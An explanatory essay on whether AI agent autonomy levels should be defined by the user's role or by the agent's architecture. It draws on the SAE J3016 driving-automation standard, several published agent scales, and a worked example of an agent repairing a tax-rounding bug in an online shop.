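# Classifying AI agent autonomy by function or by architecture

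## What an autonomy level is for, and three ways to build the same agent

An AI agent is a software system, with one or more AI models at its centre, that takes actions in an environment such as a web browser, a company's accounts or a code repository. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it in nearly these words and calls the software through which an agent acts "tools".

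Most current agents use a language model, which only produces text. It cannot open a file, but it can write a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for a named tool to run with certain inputs, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. Ordinary software around the model, called the orchestration code, scaffold or harness, reads the request, runs the tool and returns the result to the model as text. This code determines whether the tool runs at once or waits until a human agrees. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) therefore inspects the orchestration code to see how far developers have set up an agent to work by itself.

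An autonomy level is a category on a scale of how far developers designed an agent to act without its user. It is separate from the agent's capability. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator but which runs all day in the background with nobody watching. That agent is highly autonomous even though it can do very little. A far more capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) make the same point about their four-level scale in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, where an assistant and a fully autonomous agent may run on the same model and differ only in whether a human approves an action first. In practice, however, most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures.

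### What people do with a level

Autonomy scales are older than AI agents. Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea machines. The most basic use of a level is still to specify what the user has to do. Someone who sets a coding agent to work needs to know whether she must read each change before it takes effect or can check the result the next morning. Feng and colleagues name their levels after the user's role, from operator at the lowest level to observer at the highest.

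Organisations also use levels to decide how closely to watch an agent. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build agents for their own use, adopts the levels of Feng and colleagues and requires stricter controls at higher levels. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes a large enterprise that uses five levels in its governance reviews, a compromise between capturing real differences in behaviour and keeping the reviews workable. The company considers what an agent can do when deciding the level at which it may run, but capability alone does not determine that level.

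Autonomy levels also matter for regulation and liability. Legislators who want to regulate autonomous systems have to define autonomy, and the EU's AI Act, as Cihon and colleagues quote it, refers to "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". Liability for a mistake depends partly on who was supposed to be watching the agent. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates", which would describe how an agent behaves, for other developers and other agents to use. The usual precedent for such proposals is SAE J3016, the standard for levels of driving automation.

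Finally, a level lets a buyer compare products, since nearly every vendor now calls its agent autonomous. Agents with that label can differ greatly, even when they are built with the same software framework. Cihon and colleagues scored ten applications built with one such framework, AutoGen. They classified seven as never consulting the user and two as always consulting the user.

One label may not serve users, regulators and engineers alike. A user wants to know what she has to do. A regulator also wants something an outsider can verify, and an engineer may care most about how the agent works inside.

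### Two kinds of scale

A functional scale defines its levels by which tasks the system performs and what role the user keeps. J3016 is the model for functional scales. An architectural scale defines its levels by how the system is built, for example by its components or its control flow (the order in which its steps can run).

People who favour functional scales often want them to be technology-neutral, meaning that the definition applies in the same way whatever technique produces the function. A speed limit is technology-neutral because it applies equally to petrol and electric cars and would not need rewriting for a new kind of engine. An architectural scale deliberately gives up this neutrality to provide information about how an agent is built.

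The disagreement begins with the definition of "agent". *Building effective agents*, a guide for software developers from the AI company Anthropic, draws what it calls an architectural distinction. A system is a "workflow" if prewritten code directs the model and its tools, and an "agent" only if the model directs its own process. *ASTELD* (2026), a proposal for classifying agents, instead includes the user's role in its definition. An autonomous agent must be able to act without approval of each step, so a system that always stops to ask would not qualify. Adopting either definition would settle part of the dispute in advance. The broad definition from Feng and colleagues leaves the dispute open and covers every system described below.

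### One job, three builds

Suppose a company runs an online shop. One of the automated tests on its code places a sample order for three items at $3.33 each, with 5 per cent tax, and checks that the total is $10.49. The test now fails because the code charges $10.50. A recent change made the code round the tax on each item before adding it up, instead of rounding once at the end. The company gives an agent the job of finding the fault, repairing it and releasing the repaired code to the live shop.

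It could build the agent as a fixed workflow, in which the developer has set the order of steps in advance:

1. The orchestration code sends the model the test's error message and a list of the company's files, and the model names the suspicious ones.
2. The code sends the contents of those files, and the model names the lines to edit.
3. The code asks the model for twenty candidate patches, each a small set of edits.
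4. The code runs the payment test and all the older tests on every candidate, and ranks the results.
5. The code releases the patch at the top of the ranking.

Apart from the release, this is roughly the design of *Agentless*, a bug-repair system that Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) built as a deliberate alternative to agents that choose their own actions. They complained that such agents could take 30 or 40 turns over one bug, which made it very hard to find the turn that had gone wrong. In Agentless, the model does the detailed work at most stages but never chooses which stage comes next. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of thirteen coding agents and found that Agentless is a chain of ten scripts with no feedback from later stages to earlier ones. In the payment example, if all twenty patches fail, the run ends without sending the model back to look in a different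 file.

The second build is the planner–executor architecture, in which one component writes a plan and one or more others carry out its steps. Here the planner might begin with five steps: reproduce the failure, find where the shop computes the amount, correct it, run all the tests, and release the fix. The executor runs the payment test and gets $10.50. It then finds the rounding in a function that the company's invoices also use, and reports this to the planner. The planner adds a step to check the invoices before the release. The executor makes the correction, runs the tests, checks the invoices and releases the fix.

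Published systems of this type differ mainly in when the planner revises the plan. In *Plan-and-Act* (2025), it writes a new plan after every step the executor takes. In *Beyond Entangled Planning* (2026), it revises only when results conflict substantially with the plan, and then only the part that concerns the current sub-task. In *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026), the executor is instructed to check the premises of each subgoal itself and to prompt the planner to reconsider if one looks false.

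Companies have used the same division of labour on much larger jobs. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, first gave all its agents the same role and had them coordinate through a shared file. Twenty agents did about as much work as two or three, and they tended to avoid difficult tasks. Cursor then separated planners from workers, and Fortune (2026) reported that the experiment used hundreds of agents and included another role, "judges".

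The third build, the single-loop agent, has one model that decides and takes each step until it stops. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The orchestration code sends the model a prompt containing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model replies with a tool call or a message to the user. If the reply is a tool call, the code runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt again. The turn ends when the model replies with a message and no tool call.

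For the payment test, the model's first tool call might run the test, and its second might search the code for the word "tax". The third opens the file, the fourth edits it, and the fifth runs all the tests. The payment test now passes, but an invoice test fails. With that output in its prompt, the model makes another edit and runs the tests again, and they all pass. It then makes one more call to release the fix and writes a closing message describing what happened. No developer wrote down this sequence, and a second run on the same fault might take different steps.

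A single-loop agent can still keep a plan. Codex gives its model a tool for writing and updating one. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a single loop in which researchers can switch a planning tool on or off without changing the loop.

Many real systems don't fit just one of these three types. Seven of the thirteen agents Rombaut studied use a single loop as their main structure, but eleven of the thirteen combine several patterns. One of them, AutoCodeRover, moves through fixed phases and lets the model take many turns inside each, so it resembles a workflow overall and a loop within each phase. The sample is small, was chosen and analyzed by one person, and leaves out products whose code is not public. It shows that mixtures are common, but not how common they are in commercial use.

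### Two settings

The company can run each build in two ways. In the first, a human must approve each code edit and the release. In the second, the agent edits, tests and releases the code by itself, and the human only reads a report afterwards, when customers are already paying the corrected price.

Commercial agents have a similar switch. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, has a manual mode, which stops for the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, and an auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place. The user can switch modes mid-session with a few keystrokes. Codex also has an approval mode that the user can change mid-conversation. Bolin says that the orchestration code then simply adds a message with the new permissions to the prompt.

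Auto mode differs slightly from the second setting in the example. The reviewing model can block an action, and at some companies that use auto mode, an engineer reviews the agent's finished changes before they become final.

The first setting defines the human's job but not how well she does it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the permission prompts they see. When the company inserted one plainly dangerous command into the sessions of 1,053 paid testers, 13.6 per cent caught it. Anthropic published these figures to justify a change to its own product, and the testers were not working on their own code, so the exact numbers warrant some caution. The payment example assumes that the human reads what she approves.

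Three builds and two settings make six combinations:

| Build | A human approves every change | A human reads a report afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | The script pauses before it applies the chosen patch and again before the release | The script runs through all its stages, releases the top patch and files a report |
| Planner–executor architecture | The executor waits for approval of each edit and of the release | Planner and executor finish the job, release the fix and file a report |
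| Single-loop agent | The orchestration code holds every tool call that would change something until the human agrees | The loop runs until the model stops, with the fix already live, and a report follows |

All six systems do the same job, so a functional scale sorts them by the human's role. This groups the table by column, giving two levels with three systems in each. An architectural scale groups it by row, giving three categories with two systems in each. Both groupings are consistent, but the functional one omits how each system is built, and the architectural one omits the human's role.

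The two ways of classifying autonomy disagree about the single-loop agent that waits for approval. Classifying by function puts it at the same autonomy level as the fixed workflow that waits for approval, because the human has the same work to do and the same power to stop a bad release. Classifying by architecture puts it with the single-loop agent that releases the fix without approval, because the two are the same software with one setting changed.

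## How the driving standard defines levels without prescribing a design

Just as the single-loop agent can run with or without approval, a car can use the same cameras, computer and code to help its driver stay in lane on an open motorway or to drive itself through a traffic jam. J3016 treats these as two features with different levels because the person behind the wheel has a different job in each.

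SAE International, an engineering association, first issued its driving automation standard, J3016, in 2014. SAE took most of the levels from an earlier German scheme and added a sixth. It wrote the current text, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes a technically equivalent version under the same title (2021). Work on a successor began in August 2023, according to a catalogue entry of the same title from DIN, the German standards institute, but neither SAE nor ISO appears to have published one yet.

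J3016 is based on six guiding principles, one of which is to provide functional definitions. For example, it defines a driving automation system as any hardware and software that together can perform part or all of the driving task on a sustained basis. The definition is technology-neutral, so it covers both a car that follows hand-written rules and one in which a single neural network turns camera images into steering.

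Another principle was that the standard should describe rather than prescribe. In SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), an interview about the new edition, one of the people who revised J3016 compared it to a constitution, saying it should stay general while other SAE task forces write detailed definitions for their own areas.

SAE International also avoids the word "autonomous", which is central to many scales for AI agents. Robotics researchers used it for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently, but popular usage stretched it to cover anything automated. The committee objected that a car that depends on outside help for important functions is not autonomous in the researchers' sense. It added that even the most advanced driving system obeys its users' commands and so doesn't govern itself. It preferred "automation", meaning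 the use of machines to replace human labour. J3016 therefore classifies how driving is split between human and machine, not how independent the machine is in any deeper sense.

### The task and the three actors

A scale based on who does what needs a list of tasks. SAE International starts by dividing driving into three kinds of effort, following a 1985 paper by J. A. Michon on models of driver behaviour. Strategic effort is trip planning: whether to go, where, when and by which route. Tactical effort is manoeuvring in traffic, such as choosing a speed or deciding whether to overtake. Operational effort consists of the split-second, almost automatic corrections to steering, braking and acceleration that keep a car in its lane or clear of a sudden obstacle.

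The standard's central term, the dynamic driving task, covers the tactical and operational parts and leaves out the strategic one. It has six subtasks:

- steering
- speeding up and slowing down
- watching the road and preparing to respond
- carrying out the response
- planning manoeuvres
- making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals

Because the standard leaves out strategy, navigation software that picks the route doesn't raise a car's level, and neither does a taxi company's software that chooses where each driverless car goes next. A human can also help a driverless car without lowering its level. In one of SAE's examples, a Level 4 car stops because an object in its lane looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to go on. The car remains at Level 4 because it still does all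 the driving and the human only gives advice.

J3016 divides the work among three actors, which are the human user, the driving automation system, and the vehicle's other systems and components. It treats the other systems separately because some of them act on their own without changing the driver's job. Automatic emergency braking intervenes for a moment, but the driver does all the driving before and after, so a car with only this feature is at Level 0. Ordinary cruise control also leaves a car at Level 0 because it holds a speed without responding to traffic. J3016 separates the driving automation system from the rest of the vehicle by function, and SAE International acknowledges that the two may share processors and code.

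An actor's role is what the design requires of it, even if the actor does something else. Adaptive cruise control, for example, adjusts a car's speed to keep a gap to the vehicle ahead, and is designed for use by a driver who keeps watching the road. A driver who stops watching is still the driver, but is neglecting the role.

### Five questions that fix a level

SAE International sorts features into levels with five questions:

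1. Does the feature control either steering or speed?
2. Does it control both at the same time?
3. Does it also detect objects and events and respond to them?
4. Does it also perform the fallback?
5. Does it work only within a limited operating domain?

The operating domain, or "operational design domain", is the set of conditions in which the feature is designed to work, such as certain roads, speeds, weather or times of day. The fallback is what happens when the system fails or the car leaves that domain. A human can take over the driving, or either the human or the system can bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

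The answers produce six levels:

| Level | Steering and speed | Detection and response | Fallback | Operating domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system, one each | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional driving automation | System | System | Human who stays ready to take over | Limited |
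| 4, high driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

One of SAE's recurring examples is a feature that drives in dense traffic on motorways. It steers and controls speed at the same time, so it is at least Level 2. It also detects other vehicles and responds to them without the driver's help, which makes it at least Level 3.

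Then the feature reaches a crash scene it can't handle. It alerts the person in the driver's seat and keeps driving for at least several seconds while she takes over, and she steers around the wreck. Since a human performed the fallback, the feature is Level 3. It also works only on one kind of road in one kind of traffic, but the operating domain only separates Level 4 from Level 5.

The person in the driver's seat doesn't have to watch the road while a Level 3 feature is on, but she has to be "receptive" to an alert. SAE International compares this to noticing a phone ringing without having monitored it beforehand. At Level 2, she must monitor the road and the feature continuously rather than wait for an alert.

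If the maker improves the traffic-jam feature so that it can pull over by itself whenever there is a clear shoulder, it is still Level 3, because she must still take over where there is no shoulder. It becomes Level 4 only if it can reach a minimal risk condition every time one is necessary. She could then sleep through the alert and the car would still stop safely.

Level 5 has an unlimited domain, meaning that the feature has to manage all the roads and conditions that a typically skilled human driver could reasonably manage. It may therefore wait out a white-out snowstorm. A car that can drive on every road in the United States also stays at Level 5 if its maker keeps it out of Canada for legal or business reasons, since the limit isn't technological.

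No separate question covers planning manoeuvres or signalling. The system takes over both at Level 3, along with the rest of the dynamic driving task.

### A structure for the task, not for the software

SAE International also illustrates the driving task with a diagram of loops. Level 1 automates part of the innermost loop, either steering or speed control, with the associated limited detection. Level 2 automates the whole innermost loop, and Levels 3 to 5 automate both inner loops, including complete detection and response. No level includes strategy. The loops don't distinguish Levels 3, 4 and 5, which differ in fallback and operating domain.

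These loops divide up the work of driving. An engineer may read them as a plan for the software, with one program that chooses manoeuvres and another beneath it that turns the wheel, but the caption rules this out by calling the figure schematic and "not a control diagram". A maker could write a separate program for each loop or train one network to do the work of both, and the feature would have the same level.

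J3016's levels therefore don't depend on a system's software design, but they do depend on how the standard divides the task of driving. It divides driving into steering, speed control, detection and response, and fallback, and treats these as the parts that should determine the level. Another committee could have assessed overtaking decisions separately or counted route planning towards the level.

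SAE had the advantage of classifying a single, familiar job that humans already did. The same AI agent may repair payment code and book flights, and those jobs don't obviously share a list of subtasks. Anyone who wants to copy J3016 closely for agents has to find such a list or describe the user's role without one.

### One car, several levels

*Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to J3016, explains that levels apply to features rather than vehicles, because a feature may be switched off or unavailable. SAE International describes a car that offers adaptive cruise control at Level 1, highway assistance at Level 2, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and valet parking at Level 4. These four features may share much of their hardware and software.

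A driver could use most of these levels on one shopping trip. She drives to the motorway herself (Level 0), then switches on the highway assistance and keeps watching the road (Level 2). When traffic thickens, she changes to the traffic-jam feature and can look away as long as she responds to alerts (Level 3). She takes over again to leave the motorway, gets out at the shops, and the car finds its own parking space (Level 4). Her job changes each time, even though nobody has altered the software. The level of the feature and the level of the vehicle are the same only in a vehicle built solely for driverless operation.

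Under J3016's approach, the two settings of the online shop's single-loop agent would be two features of one system, each with its own level.

A feature's description also needs to include its operating domain along with its level, because a Level 4 parking feature and a Level 4 city taxi have little in common apart from how they divide the work with the user. SAE International calls the combination of level and domain a "usage specification".

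### Names that look like scores

SAE International describes the level numbers, 0 to 5, as nominal, meaning that they serve as names rather than ranks. Level 4 is not better than Level 3, and it needn't be more sophisticated or be developed later. Airport shuttles on enclosed courses have operated at Level 4 for decades, and they are much easier to build than a Level 3 feature that handles mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads.

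SAE also rejects fractional levels such as 2.5 or 4.7. The traffic-jam feature that can pull over only where there is a shoulder is Level 3, and calling it "partial Level 4" would be a mistake. The driver needs to know that she may have to take over, even if she usually won't.

The levels are ordered by how much of the driving the system takes over, so the claim that they are purely nominal is only partly convincing. Because the questions are cumulative, a Level 3 system does everything that defines Level 2 and more. In its account of the levels' origin, SAE International even describes a "step-wise progression" through them. Readers can easily mistake this order for a ranking by merit.

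Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, argue that this happens. Companies advertise some hands-off assistance systems as "Level 2+", which suggests something close to Level 3 although the driver must still supervise. The paper's main evidence is a three-hour workshop with seven experts based in Europe, supplemented by a selection of media items and owners' manuals. This evidence shows that such labels exist, but not how many people they mislead.

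Specialists can confuse these terms too. Kim and colleagues list lane keeping assistance as a Level 1 feature, but SAE excludes systems of that name because they intervene only momentarily. The feature Kim and colleagues describe keeps the car centred in its lane, which SAE calls lane centering and places at Level 1.

Kim and colleagues also object that one number combines what the system can do, and where, with what the human must do, and they would describe these separately. SAE concedes part of this, as its text treats the division of roles and the operating conditions as independent dimensions that it merged for simplicity. The merger affects only the top of the scale, and every other boundary between levels depends on who performs which part of the task.

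### "Assigned, rather than measured"

Under section 8.2 of J3016, levels are "assigned, rather than measured". The manufacturer assigns a level to express its design intent, which covers what the feature should do and what the user is expected to do. SAE International states that no complete set of tests can conclusively identify or verify a feature's level. It also warns that observation alone cannot answer the questions in its flow chart for classifying features.

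When a car slows down, stops in its lane and turns on its hazard lights, it may be using a Level 4 feature that is performing its own fallback, because a stop in the lane can count as a minimal risk condition. It may instead be using a Level 3 feature whose user ignored an alert, after which a separate safety function stopped the car. The two cases differ in whether the maker was relying on a human to respond, which someone watching from the roadside can't see.

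Since the level reflects intent, a single failure doesn't automatically change it. A Level 5 feature that meets a road it can't handle doesn't drop to Level 4. A person who falls asleep while a Level 3 feature is driving still has the job of taking over and is failing to do it. Likewise, if a company is testing a feature it intends to sell as Level 4, the feature is Level 4 even though a test driver has to supervise it for now.

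This approach helps users, who need to know their job before they set off and couldn't learn it from a level that changed with every lapse. *Driving Automation Definitions* describes the stated level and operating domain as the developer's promise to the public about what the feature can do.

However, makers may not describe the promise to the public in those terms. SAE International expects them to explain a feature's abilities and limits through channels such as the owner's manual. When Kim and colleagues examined manuals for Level 2 systems from companies including Tesla, Ford and BMW, they found that the manuals used brand names for the features instead of SAE levels.

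### When a maker promises too little

A manufacturer that assigns its own level can also understate it. Suppose a company builds a feature that handles nearly all driving on city streets and tells owners to supervise it at all times. SAE International bases roles on both the design and the instructions to the user, so the company has a strong case for calling the feature Level 2. A critic might suspect that the company intends the car to drive itself and wants to avoid the responsibility that comes with Level 3.

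The critic can appeal to the standard's description of a Level 2 feature as unable to recognise or respond to some events. But to prove that the company has understated the level, she would have to show that the feature has no such gaps within its operating domain, and a thousand good trips wouldn't prove that. SAE's criteria are also minimum capabilities, so exceeding the Level 2 requirements doesn't by itself raise a feature's level. Internal documents might show what the company intended, but outsiders seldom have them.

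Carmakers in China have faced this kind of dispute over liability. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* reports that after accidents, companies often argued that a feature was merely an assistant and that the driver had failed to pay attention. The industry's marketing had used phrases such as "L2.9 smart driving" and "quasi-autonomous driving". A company that did both could market a feature as almost Level 3 while accepting only the liability that comes with Level 2.

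The same article describes a crash in Jiangxi Province in October 2025, in which a Changan car in assisted-driving mode hit a trailer that had broken down in its lane. A family of three died. The driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds, and official investigators named over-reliance on the system and distraction as the primary causes. That finding is consistent with a Level 2 feature, which requires the driver to watch the road. It shows how much can depend on the role a level gives the driver, but it doesn't show that Changan assigned the wrong level.

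SAE already answers this criticism in J3016. The standard is a taxonomy that imposes no requirements and makes no judgement about performance. A feature that occasionally relies on a remote human for its fallback can be classified as Level 3 rather than Level 4, but SAE holds that this doesn't show the feature is "non-compliant" or "unsafe". SAE also describes the levels as technical rather than legal, so they don't determine who is liable for a crash.

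SAE did not write J3016 to police carmakers, so it is reasonable not to fault the standard for failing to do so. But SAE does list helping to define the scope of laws and regulations among the standard's purposes, and this defense is weaker when legislators use the levels to decide which rules apply. A company that chooses its own level may then also be choosing which rules it must follow.

China has responded by adding requirements outside the taxonomy. Its new mandatory standards cover Level 2 as well as Levels 3 and 4, City News Service reports, so a company can't avoid them entirely by choosing the lower label. For Levels 3 and 4, the standards also include reviews of the maker's safety case and confirmatory tests, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*.

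## The case for classifying agents by what they do and what the user does

A scale for AI agents that lacks a list of subtasks like SAE's can start from the user's role, as Feng and colleagues do. They define the user as whoever makes the initial request, whether a person or another AI agent.

### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues describe one imaginary agent at all five of their levels. Its model can operate ordinary on-screen programs, its tools let it browse the web, run code and write documents, and it shares a computer with its user. The user always asks for help finding out how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022, and only the division of work between user and agent changes from level to level.

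| Level | User's role | How the research proceeds | Control the user must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarises reports and completes lines of code | She manages the plan and starts or approves each action |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user edits the agent's draft plan, gives the agent the reading and keeps the data analysis for herself | She and the agent can hand work to each other, and she can see its progress |
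| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user which topics to explore further | She can give detailed feedback, not just a yes or no |
| 4 | Approver | The agent starts without waiting for comments on its plan, and stops only when it is stuck or needs a sign-off | She approves consequential actions and can set the conditions for asking |
| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the whole report by itself | She can read its activity log and switch it off |

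The difference between neighbouring levels can be small. Before writing the report, the Level 3 agent might ask the user what she wants from it, while the Level 4 agent chooses a casual document with bullet points and asks her to confirm. Both agents pause at the same moment, but at Level 4 the user only accepts or rejects a choice the agent has already made.

Feng and colleagues don't treat a higher level as better. They recommend Level 1 for expert work where an agent's mistakes would have serious consequences. They see a case for Level 5 mainly where the agent can't affect the outside world, or where a user's interventions would make the result worse.

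The five descriptions are sketches of an agent that nobody built or tested. Feng and colleagues hold the model, tools, environment and request constant, but not the orchestration code or the screens through which the user takes part. For example, a Level 2 agent needs some way to hand over half-finished work, which a Level 5 agent lacks. The comparison is therefore good evidence that autonomy can change while capability stays the same, but weaker evidence that it can change without a change in architecture.

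### Other functional scales

The idea of ignoring mechanism has an earlier source in the debate over artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that is at least as capable as a human at most tasks. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine definitions of AGI and drew six principles from them, the first of which was "Focus on Capabilities, not Processes". They argued that what a machine can do is easier to measure than whether it thinks, and matters more for its effects on the world. A definition tied to a mechanism can also require something unnecessary. One from 1997 required a system to rival the human brain in complexity, but the networks behind current language models perform well without learning as humans do.

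Morris and colleagues noted that progress in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, might one day make it possible to measure a model's processes.

Morris and colleagues' principle is about what counts as AGI, so it only partly supports a functional scale of autonomy. It gives a reason to ignore how an agent works, but it is a principle for judging capability, which Feng and colleagues want to keep separate from autonomy. Morris and colleagues also separate the two to some extent, with a second scale for autonomy on which the AI goes from tool to consultant, collaborator, expert and finally agent. In their view, greater capability makes the higher levels possible but doesn't oblige anyone to use them. For example, a learner driver will still need to practise with the automation off, even when cars can drive themselves everywhere.

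The two groups disagree about how closely capability and autonomy are linked. Morris and colleagues expected full autonomy to become likely only with AI that matches or exceeds the top 1 per cent of skilled adults across most cognitive tasks. Feng and colleagues reply that a strong model is useful at every level of autonomy, and that a weak one can run unsupervised if its job is simple enough.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, stay closer to the driving standard. They adapt its six levels to agents in general, using "principal" for the person or system that directs the agent:

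- **A.0, no autonomy:** the system acts only as the principal dictates.
- **A.1, restricted:** it can do a single task, and the principal directly oversees everything else.
- **A.2, partial:** it can do a range of tasks, but the principal must stay engaged and ready to take control.
- **A.3, intermediate:** it can do most tasks independently but relies on the principal's input for critical decisions.
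- **A.4, high:** it can do all tasks in certain circumstances, and the principal keeps oversight for when those circumstances don't hold.
- **A.5, full:** it can do all tasks without oversight.

The scale doesn't copy J3016 exactly. At J3016's Level 3, the car does all the driving and the human waits for an alert, while at A.3 the human still makes the important decisions. But the scale is just as technology-neutral. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use it, along with scales for three other properties, to profile four systems that have very little in common internally: the Go-playing program AlphaGo, a Waymo driverless car, and two language-model systems.

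*Defining AI Agents* sorts these scales by what they measure. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel measure the agent's task performance, Morris and colleagues the agent's role, and Feng and colleagues the user's role. The compendium adds a four-level scale from the OECD, in which the system only makes recommendations, acts if a human approves, acts unless a human stops it, or acts with no human involved. None of these four scales defines a level by a component or control flow.

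A functional scale can still place the same agent at two levels. Suppose the online shop's single-loop agent could do the whole payment repair unaided, but the company makes it wait for approval. It "can" perform every task, which suggests A.5, but a human makes the critical decisions, which suggests A.3. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) removes this ambiguity by defining autonomy as how complex a task an agent can reliably handle without human help. By that measure the agent is equally autonomous whether or not it has to wait, so its score doesn't show what the employee has to do. The case for functional levels therefore depends on a scale that measures how people and the agent actually divide the work.

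Even scales that do describe this division are hard to translate into one another. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents and includes only those with at least intermediate autonomy. It equates A.3 with Level 2 of the user-role scale, where user and agent plan and work together. But an agent that works independently and turns to a human for critical decisions seems to fit Level 3 or Level 4 at least as well.

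### The argument and the payment test

The case for leaving architecture out of the levels has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A level should tell people who decides and who must watch.
2. One architecture can support several divisions of work between human and agent.
3. Different architectures can support the same division of work.
4. Therefore, architecture should not fix the level.

Classifying an agent by its user's role tells people who decides and who must watch. Suppose an employee starts the payment repair on a Friday evening, knowing only that the agent is single-loop. She can't tell whether the new price will go live that night or wait for her until Monday. If a colleague tells her that she is the approver, she can. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* uses the user's role to assess risk. The assessor picks one of the five user roles, and ARC treats Levels 1 and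 2 as low risk, Levels 3 and 4 as medium and Level 5 as high, before combining this with other risk scores. The assessor can pick the role without knowing whether the agent has a planner.

This premise is about what a level is for, so an experiment can't settle it. If autonomy means acting without the user, as Feng and colleagues define it, the premise is close to true by definition. Anthropic's guide for developers distinguishes agents from workflows by whether the model directs its own process, and someone who defines autonomy that way has little reason to accept the premise. Most of the dispute over whether to use a functional or an architectural scale comes from this disagreement about what autonomy means.

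The premise also requires specifying whose role the level describes. In the planner–executor build, the planner gives the executor its instructions, so under Feng and colleagues' definition the planner is the executor's user. When the executor reports that invoices use the same rounding function and the planner adds a step to check them, the planner acts somewhat like a consultant. The human, meanwhile, may only be observing the whole system. A level for the executor and a level for the whole system could both be correct, but the employee needs the level for the whole system.

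**One architecture, several divisions of work.** The single-loop agent can do the payment repair at every level:

- As operator, the employee finds the faulty rounding herself and asks the agent to rewrite that line.
- As collaborator, she corrects the invoices while the agent corrects the checkout, and she can take over its half at any time.
- As consultant, she answers when the agent asks whether the shop should round tax per item or per order.
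- As approver, she reads and accepts each edit and the release.
- As observer, she reads a report after the new price is live.

The loop stays the same across roles, while the instructions, permissions and screens change. This largely addresses a limitation of Feng and colleagues' example, which didn't hold the architecture constant.

The fixed workflow is less flexible. Its developer can easily add or remove a pause for approval. She can also add a question, such as which of the top three patches the employee prefers, but it will appear at the same point in every run, even when the answer doesn't matter. Free collaboration is harder to support, because the script can't continue from the employee's half-finished edit unless the developer wrote a step for that. So the premise holds for several levels but not all. An architecture can limit the levels a company can offer, but the company still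 chooses among them.

Agents with different architectures can divide work with the user in the same way. If the company lets all three builds release the fix by themselves, the employee has the same job with each. She can't stop the release, and knowing that one build contains a planner wouldn't change what she has to do.

The match is less exact when she approves each change. The fixed workflow always stops twice. The single-loop agent stops three times in the run described earlier, because it makes two edits, and might stop ten times in another. She has the same role and power to refuse with both systems, but her workload differs, which could affect how carefully she reads. A functional scale that describes only her role omits this difference.

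Products on the market offer some support for both claims about architecture. The project's website, AI Agent Index (2025), places chat agents at Levels 1 to 3, browser agents at Levels 4 to 5, and enterprise agents at Levels 1 to 2 during design and Levels 3 to 5 once deployed. Staufer and colleagues describe these enterprise products as typically workflow builders, in which a model acts within individual steps. One kind of product therefore spans several levels, and once deployed it can be at the same level as a browser agent, which is a different kind of product.

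This evidence is limited because Staufer and colleagues grouped products mainly by how people use them, not by control flow, and relied on public information without testing how the agents behaved. Designing a workflow and running it are also different jobs, often done by different users. The index supports the claim that an autonomy level belongs to a particular use of a product more strongly than the claim that architecture and autonomy are independent.

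If a level is meant to help the employee understand what a system requires of her, it should be based on what the agent and the user do. She can't work this out from the name of the architecture, because the requirements can differ between systems that share an architecture and be the same across different architectures. Architecture may still be relevant to safety and worth asking about.

### Agents have no common task to divide

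Unlike J3016, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't list the parts of the work they divide. They refer to "the majority of tasks" and "all tasks", so the classification can depend on how someone counts tasks. In the payment example, the planner began with five steps, the last of which was the release. If the agent does the first four and the employee does the release, the agent has done most of the tasks, but the employee has kept the only step that can charge a customer the wrong amount. If the company counted the entire repair as one task and the release as another, the agent would have done only half of the tasks.

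A complete list for agents in general is probably not feasible. Morris and colleagues made a similar point about AGI, arguing that nobody can list everything a sufficiently general system might do.

Feng and colleagues avoid the problem by describing the user's role, which makes sense for both code repair and flight booking. However, this makes their boundaries less precise. At Level 1 the user does the long-term planning, but the paper doesn't define where long-term planning ends and short-term planning begins. It is much easier to tell whether a feature controls steering and speed at the same time, which is a question in J3016's flow chart.

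Another reply is to write a separate scale for each field of work. *A Survey of Data Agents* (2025) does this for agents that handle data-related tasks, with six levels modelled on J3016. As the levels rise, the human goes from doing the work to supervising it to having no involvement. People can agree on a list of subtasks more easily within one field. The drawback is that a general-purpose agent may need a different level for each kind of work, though J3016 already allows several levels within one car.

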